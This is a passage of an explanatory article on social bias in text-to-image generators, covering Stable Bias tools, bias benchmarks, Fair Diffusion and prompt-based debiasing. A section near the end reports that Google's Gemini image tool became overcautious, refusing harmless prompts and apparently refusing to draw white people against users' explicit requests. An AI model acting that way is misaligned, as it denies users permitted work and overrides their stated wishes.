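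The demo page also gives results for social assistants, social workers and psychologists. Women make up 75 to 84% of the US workforce in these jobs, but typical pay rises from $18 to $24 to $39 an hour, in that order. The share of generated images in the two white male clusters also rises, from 10.5% to 22.1% to 49.8%. Three jobs are too few to establish a link with pay, but a comparison by gender alone would not have suggested one.

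### Looking through the pictures

Luccioni and colleagues also built tools for browsing the pictures, both for people without technical training and for their own use. In the newsletter, Hugging Face recommends the tools for storytelling and auditing.

The oldest tool, Hugging Face's *Diffusion Bias Explorer*, shows two sets of pictures side by side. The user picks a model, a job and, optionally, an adjective for each set. The tool helped the researchers notice how uniform the pictures of some professions were, with CEOs in ties and nurses in scrubs. They also found that portraits of painters often look like paintings.

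An early version covered only Stable Diffusion. Vice's *This Tool Lets Anyone See the Bias in AI Image Generators* reported that "supportive" or "compassionate" made women more likely to appear, while "ambitious" or "assertive" made men far more likely to appear across many jobs. The preprint's counts support this only in part. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, 36% of pictures with "compassionate" and 43% with "supportive" fell in clusters where "man" is the most common gender word. The share was 58% with "assertive", but also 57% with "gentle" and 66% with "modest", which the researchers list as feminine. Adjectives clearly affect the pictures, but not always in the expected direction, and somebody browsing a few striking pairs could easily miss that.

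Average Diffusion Faces lines up all the faces for a job and blends them into one. The more the faces vary, the blurrier the average. The average postal worker wears a cap in all three systems, for example, while the average hairdresser is blurrier than most. The method doesn't need a gender or ethnicity classifier.

The face clustering tool displays the identity clusters, and some of them show clear stereotypes. The fourth largest of the 24 consists entirely of people in large traditional headdresses, generated from prompts with Native American terms. In another, where most prompts contain "non-binary", everyone has similar glasses and a similar haircut.

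Two more tools search for similar pictures without relying on a trained model, which could itself be biased. One compares colourfulness. DALL-E 2's pictures were the most colourful on average, and in all three systems pictures of men were less colourful than those of the other gender groups. The other tool describes a picture by its small visual patterns, much as a search engine describes a page by its words. It turned up rows of identical bookshelves and signs in gibberish English. It also found that some pictures for "stocker", a person who fills shelves, showed an imaginary breed of dog.

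Most of these tools had stopped working by about 2025. Of the ten apps on the project's own page, the executive summary was running, one colourfulness tool was paused until a visitor opened it, and the other eight showed errors. In a second set that Hugging Face kept under another account, *DiffusionBiasExplorer* and *Average_diffusion_faces* were running, but *DiffusionFaceClustering* and *DiffusionClustering* had failed. Readers would need the last two to check the cluster figures, although their code and cluster files were still online. Other people have copied the Explorer, and one adaptation, AIML-TUDA's *FairDiffusionExplorer*, was still running more recently.

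### Limits of the method

Luccioni and colleagues based their gender and ethnicity terms on US census categories and added synonyms. They acknowledge that the gender terms miss much of transgender experience and of gender outside the United States. The workforce figures are also American and cover only women and men, so there is no figure to compare with the roughly 6% of DALL-E 2's profession images that fell in a cluster built almost entirely from "non-binary" prompts. Because the terms and figures are American, the results are little help in assessing the newsletter's own examples of cultural bias, such as houses in Beijing and brides in red saris.

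The models used to measure bias have biases of their own. The captioning model was trained on MS-COCO, and BLIP on MS-COCO, VQA v2.0 and part of LAION-400M, so both may have picked up biases from those datasets. A captioning model that associates hard hats with men might write "man" for an ambiguous figure in a hard hat, making the image generator look more stereotyped than it is. The clusters could have a similar flaw. If the reference pictures of white men often show suits, a picture of a CEO in a suit may be grouped with them partly because of the clothes. The researchers looked at pictures of laboratory technicians from several clusters and found that they matched the cluster descriptions, which is reassuring for that job but doesn't rule out the problem for CEOs.

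DALL-E 2's scores are also harder to interpret because the researchers could reach the system only through OpenAI's interface. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it had added a technique to make the system's pictures of people more diverse, and many observers suspected that it worked by quietly adding words to users' prompts. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether this happened to their prompts, or even whether they were using the same model from one day to the next. If the technique was active, the underlying model was probably even less diverse than its last-place scores suggest. Otherwise, the scores may understate the diversity of the images that ordinary users saw.

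## What the newsletter proposed, and how it has fared

One of the newsletter's main proposals was that developers document their systems, so that outsiders would have less to guess about. Hugging Face wanted developers to publish what they learn about a model's biases alongside the model, for example in its model card, the description that accompanies it on the Hub. Developers could learn about those biases through bias metrics, red-teaming, and exploration tools like those of Stable Bias.

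### Red-teaming and model cards

Hugging Face acknowledged that red-teaming was done ad hoc and that the randomness in image generation made failures hard to reproduce. The only open collection of red-teaming prompts it knew of was Anthropic's, which is entirely English text.

A benchmark that fixes the wording of its prompts and repeats them enough times can let other researchers count how often a failure of this kind occurs. For example, *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but managed the reverse pairing.

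Documentation seems to have improved less. Vice and colleagues counted about 56,000 text-to-image models on the Hub, and wrote that people often share adapted models there without sufficiently acknowledging potential biases. They did not count how many model cards report bias results, so this is an impression.

### Many benchmarks, no standard

Some benchmarks already existed when Hugging Face wrote that there was no standard one. ENTIGEN, with 246 prompts, dates from 2022. Luo and colleagues list six benchmarks besides their own, each with 100 to 3,630 prompts.

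BiasIG has 47,040 prompts, which cover 179 professions, 11 sets of social relations and 12 pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor". Some prompts leave identity open ("a nurse"), and others specify it ("a male nurse") to test whether the image matches the prompt. A vision-language model labels the sex, race and age of each person shown, and its labels matched those of human annotators 97.9% of the time on a test set of 1,000 generated images.

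For prompts that leave identity open, the score is

S = ½ · [(p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1]

where p is the mix of people in the pictures and q is the real mix, taken from US workforce figures for jobs and world population figures for everything else. This scale is generous. If women hold half the posts in a job and a model draws only men, then p = (0, 1), q = (0.5, 0.5) and S = 0.85. The lowest possible score is 0.5, because proportions are never negative. The eight models tested scored between 82 and 89 out of 100, which is less impressive than it looks.

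BiasIG's pairs of opposites are more informative. If a model had simply seen too few pictures of Black people, it should draw too few of them for both "rich" and "poor". Instead, all eight models tended to change the mix of people depending on the word's meaning, and associated white people with the more flattering word in each pair. Adding more pictures of underrepresented groups to the training data would therefore not be enough if the new pictures carried the same associations.

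In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) added human judgement. They gave 1,057 German and English prompts about occupations to five models, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and generated 21,140 images. Visitors to a website then compared two models' pictures for the same prompt and voted on which did better on bias, image quality and fit to the prompt.

DALL-E 3 ranked as the least biased model overall, which matches the software's measurements. Midjourney ranked first in the English comparisons, although the software classified 70% of its faces as white, compared with 43% of DALL-E 3's. There were only 251 English comparisons for ten possible pairs of models, about 25 per pair, so this ranking could easily change with more votes.

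BAFIS also complicates the newsletter's association of English with narrow Western values, because English prompts produced more varied faces than German ones. Switching from English to German raised the share of white faces from 68% to 97% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and raised it for three of the other four models too. However, this comparison concerns the language of the prompts, not that of the training data.

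Neither benchmark has become a standard. BAFIS builds on the prompts of MAGBIG, one of the earlier benchmarks, but other recent audits mostly use their own prompts and measures, so their results can't be compared on a common scale.

### Has bias fallen?

Vice and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models released between August 2022 and December 2024 were becoming less biased. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown found no steady improvement over four generations of Stable Diffusion.

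The two studies hardly conflict, because they measured different things. Vice and colleagues asked each model for pictures of 100 random objects. Their score penalises, among other things, unrequested objects, such as a tree in a picture of an apple. It may be a good measure of how well a model follows instructions, but it doesn't measure what kinds of people the model draws as engineers.

Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations, using five wordings of each prompt, and used the face-analysis program DeepFace to classify each person as a man or a woman. Women hold about half the jobs in these occupations on average, according to the US figures in the paper.

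| Model | Men in the pictures (%) | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs (points) | Shortfall, ten historically female jobs (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0 | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0 | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |

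The paper's headline claim that models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average combines two of these columns. The average shortfall is 20 to 31 points across all jobs, and 46 is SDXL's figure for the historically female jobs alone.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model, is about seven points closer than version 1.5 to the gender balance of the workforce, but no closer to an even split. It draws more women as teachers and social workers, which brings it closer to the workforce, but 98% of its pilots are men, compared with 80 to 88% in the earlier models. Across the ten historically male jobs, its figures imply that about 95% of the people are men, compared with about 94% for version 1.5.

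The absolute levels may also be wrong. In every model Gupta and Brown tested, most hair stylists were men. Stable Bias had found that nearly all the hairdressers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is very closely related to version 1.5, were women. A classifier that mistook many women for men would explain the contradiction, but when one of the authors checked 50 images, only two labels looked wrong. Different prompts could explain some of the contradiction, since the share of men in a given job typically varied by about 13 points between the five prompt wordings in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

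Studies can rate the same model very differently. SDXL is the most skewed of the four models Gupta and Brown tested, yet it has the best score of the eight in BiasIG on prompts that leave identity open. BiasIG also measures race and age, and covers far more than jobs. Gupta and Brown ran SDXL at 512 by 512 pixels, half its usual width and height, which may have affected the images.

Whether models appear to exaggerate gender differences can also depend on which country's statistics are used. Klassert and colleagues compared their results with German employment figures and found that the models did not exaggerate gender differences overall. In technical jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 produced images that were less male-dominated than the German workforce. However, the two lists of jobs matched only loosely, and some of the German prompts used feminine job titles, which explicitly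 specify a woman and may have made the models look more balanced.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. The prompts named no job, only "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone", and each model generated 400 images per prompt. DeepFace classified 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. It classified about 96% of both models' people as white.

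OpenAI's model was extremely sensitive to wording. For "a human being", 99.2% of the people were men, but for "someone", 72.5% were women.

The results also depend on how race is measured. DeepFace classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black, and 38 of GPT's. But when Balestrio measured skin colour directly, after correcting for lighting, Gemini's people had darker skin on average than GPT's. Balestrio thinks blush and other make-up on Gemini's many women may explain part of the difference.

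These audits don't show that bias has fallen in general. The best evidence of progress is the smaller shortfall of women in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images, and that is limited to certain jobs. The 2026 commercial systems generated almost only white people for all four prompts, so that result is harder to attribute to the choice of method.

### Steering the picture with Fair Diffusion

The newsletter illustrates one possible remedy with pictures of firefighters from Fair Diffusion, a method that Luccioni helped to develop. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) proposed correcting a trained model while it generates pictures, without retraining it.

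Someone first writes a lookup table of prompts that need correction. The entry for "firefighter" might contain the phrases "female person" and "male person". When a user asks for a firefighter, the program finds this entry and picks one of the two phrases, each with a 50% chance. If it picks "female person", it steers the picture towards that phrase and away from "male person".

The steering happens during denoising. At each step, the program also estimates the noise for each phrase in the table entry, and adds a third term to the usual guidance calculation:

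ε = ε(no prompt) + g · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)] + γ

Here g is the guidance scale, and γ combines the push towards one phrase with the push away from the other. The program applies γ only where the phrases make the most difference, so the clothes, background and composition mostly stay the same.

To use the method, someone must already know about the bias, name the attribute in words the model responds to, and choose the target proportions and the strength of the push. The target need not be an even split, because the user can change the mix by changing the odds of the random choice.

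*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations. It grouped the occupations by whether women or men predominated in the training data. In both groups, the method moved the median share of women to within four points of 50%. Some occupations remained outside that range. "Dishwasher" was difficult because the model confused the worker with the machine.

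BiasIG rates Fair Diffusion less favorably. Fair Diffusion raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 86.6 to 89.2, while PreciseDebias, a method that uses a language model to rewrite prompts, reached 93.4. The gain may be small partly because Fair Diffusion and BiasIG use different targets. Fair Diffusion's target is usually an even split, whereas BiasIG's follows the US workforce, so BiasIG scores an even split of mechanics as an error.

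Correcting one attribute can also skew another. When Luo and colleagues prompted a fast version of SDXL with "tennis player", 51% of the players were women. When they specified a South Asian player, the share fell to 22%. A program that added ethnicities to prompts to make the pictures more diverse could therefore worsen the gender balance.

### Changing what the system receives

Companies can also intervene without involving the user. In 2022, OpenAI added a technique to DALL-E 2 that aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

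That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement did not include the underlying percentages. It could mean an increase from 1% of users to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. It also measures users' impressions, and a set of pictures can look diverse while differing greatly from the makeup of the world's population. OpenAI's users could not see the target or how the company pursued it, whereas with Fair Diffusion, whoever writes the table can see the target.

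Users can instead ask for diversity in their prompts. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions containing explicit diversity instructions. The table gives the share of women in the images for two of the paper's five occupations.

| Model | CEOs, plain prompt (%) | CEOs, diversity prompt (%) | Software engineers, plain prompt (%) | Software engineers, diversity prompt (%) |
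|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemini Imagen 4.0 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 | 33 | 0 | 43 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each figure is based on about ten pictures, so small changes aren't meaningful, but Grok-2's shift from no women to only women is unlikely to be chance. Race shifted similarly in Imagen's pictures of CEOs, who were all white with the plain prompt and never white with the diversity prompt.

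This is likely because the model draws one person at a time and has no record of the previous nine. If it treats "diverse" as "not a white man", it will make the same substitution every time. Fair Diffusion avoids this by making a new random choice for each picture.

### Who decides what society should look like?

All these methods need a target mix, and their developers mostly leave the choice to someone else. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues retrain a model towards whatever mix the user defines, and demonstrate this with 75% young and 25% old people. *FairGen* (2025) presents a way to maintain any chosen mix, but treats the definition of a fair mix as out of scope.

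Hugging Face described a dilemma for developers. A model that copies the patterns in its data also copies society's inequalities, but if developers build models that "represent society as we wish it to be", somebody has to decide whose wishes count. Values differ between cultures and change over time, and a model updated to reflect those changes could still underrepresent groups that society already overlooks.

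Mirroring society also requires choosing which society to mirror. Pictures of "a nurse" could match the workforce of the United States, of Germany or of the whole world. Luo and colleagues describe their own reference figures as practical proxies, not universal targets for fairness.

Google ran into the problem in February 2024, when it suspended the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after introducing it. According to Gizmodo (2024), users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by the app's apparent refusal to draw white people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf and acknowledged that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

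Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, who gave two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

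Critics saw a political motive. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Elon Musk was among those who called Google "woke". Others saw a good-faith but imperfect attempt to show variety, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*.

The critics had a strong case about the pictures themselves. A picture of a German soldier in 1943 should match the historical record, and a model has no reason to draw a Black Nazi, whether it aims to show society as it is or as it should be. Refusing to draw white people is worse, because it overrides users' explicit requests. Google also didn't let users see or turn off its policy on whom to show.

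None of this counts against varying the people shown for "a firefighter", since the user hasn't said what the person should look like and the system has to choose. Defenders of this approach can fairly say that leaving the model alone is also a policy. Stable Bias found that nearly all of DALL-E 2's CEOs resembled one group of mostly white, male reference pictures, though the prompts hadn't asked for this.

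Two years after the suspension, about 96% of the people in Balestrio's pictures from Gemini were white. Balestrio treated the models as black boxes, so the audit doesn't show whether Google had weakened its diversity tuning or the newer model behaved differently. In either case, Google had still decided how "a person" looks by default when users don't specify.

### Stakes depend on use

Hugging Face argued that the harm from bias depends on how people use a model. In its example of the graphic designer, the user knows what the picture should look like, so even a badly skewed model may require only a few extra attempts.

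In its other example, the police sketch, the picture should resemble one particular person, so a balanced mix of faces would not help. The danger is that the model uses its associations to fill in details the witness did not give, and the witness may come to accept them.

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) measured one such association in three commercial generators. They requested ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, changing only whether the person came from a high-income or a low-income family. In the high-income portraits, 96.4% of the faces fell in the lighter half of a ten-point skin-tone scale, compared with 69.4% in the low-income ones. The study didn't involve police sketches, but if a sketch tool had the same association and a witness remembered only that a suspect looked poor, the tool could produce a darker face than the one the witness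 saw.
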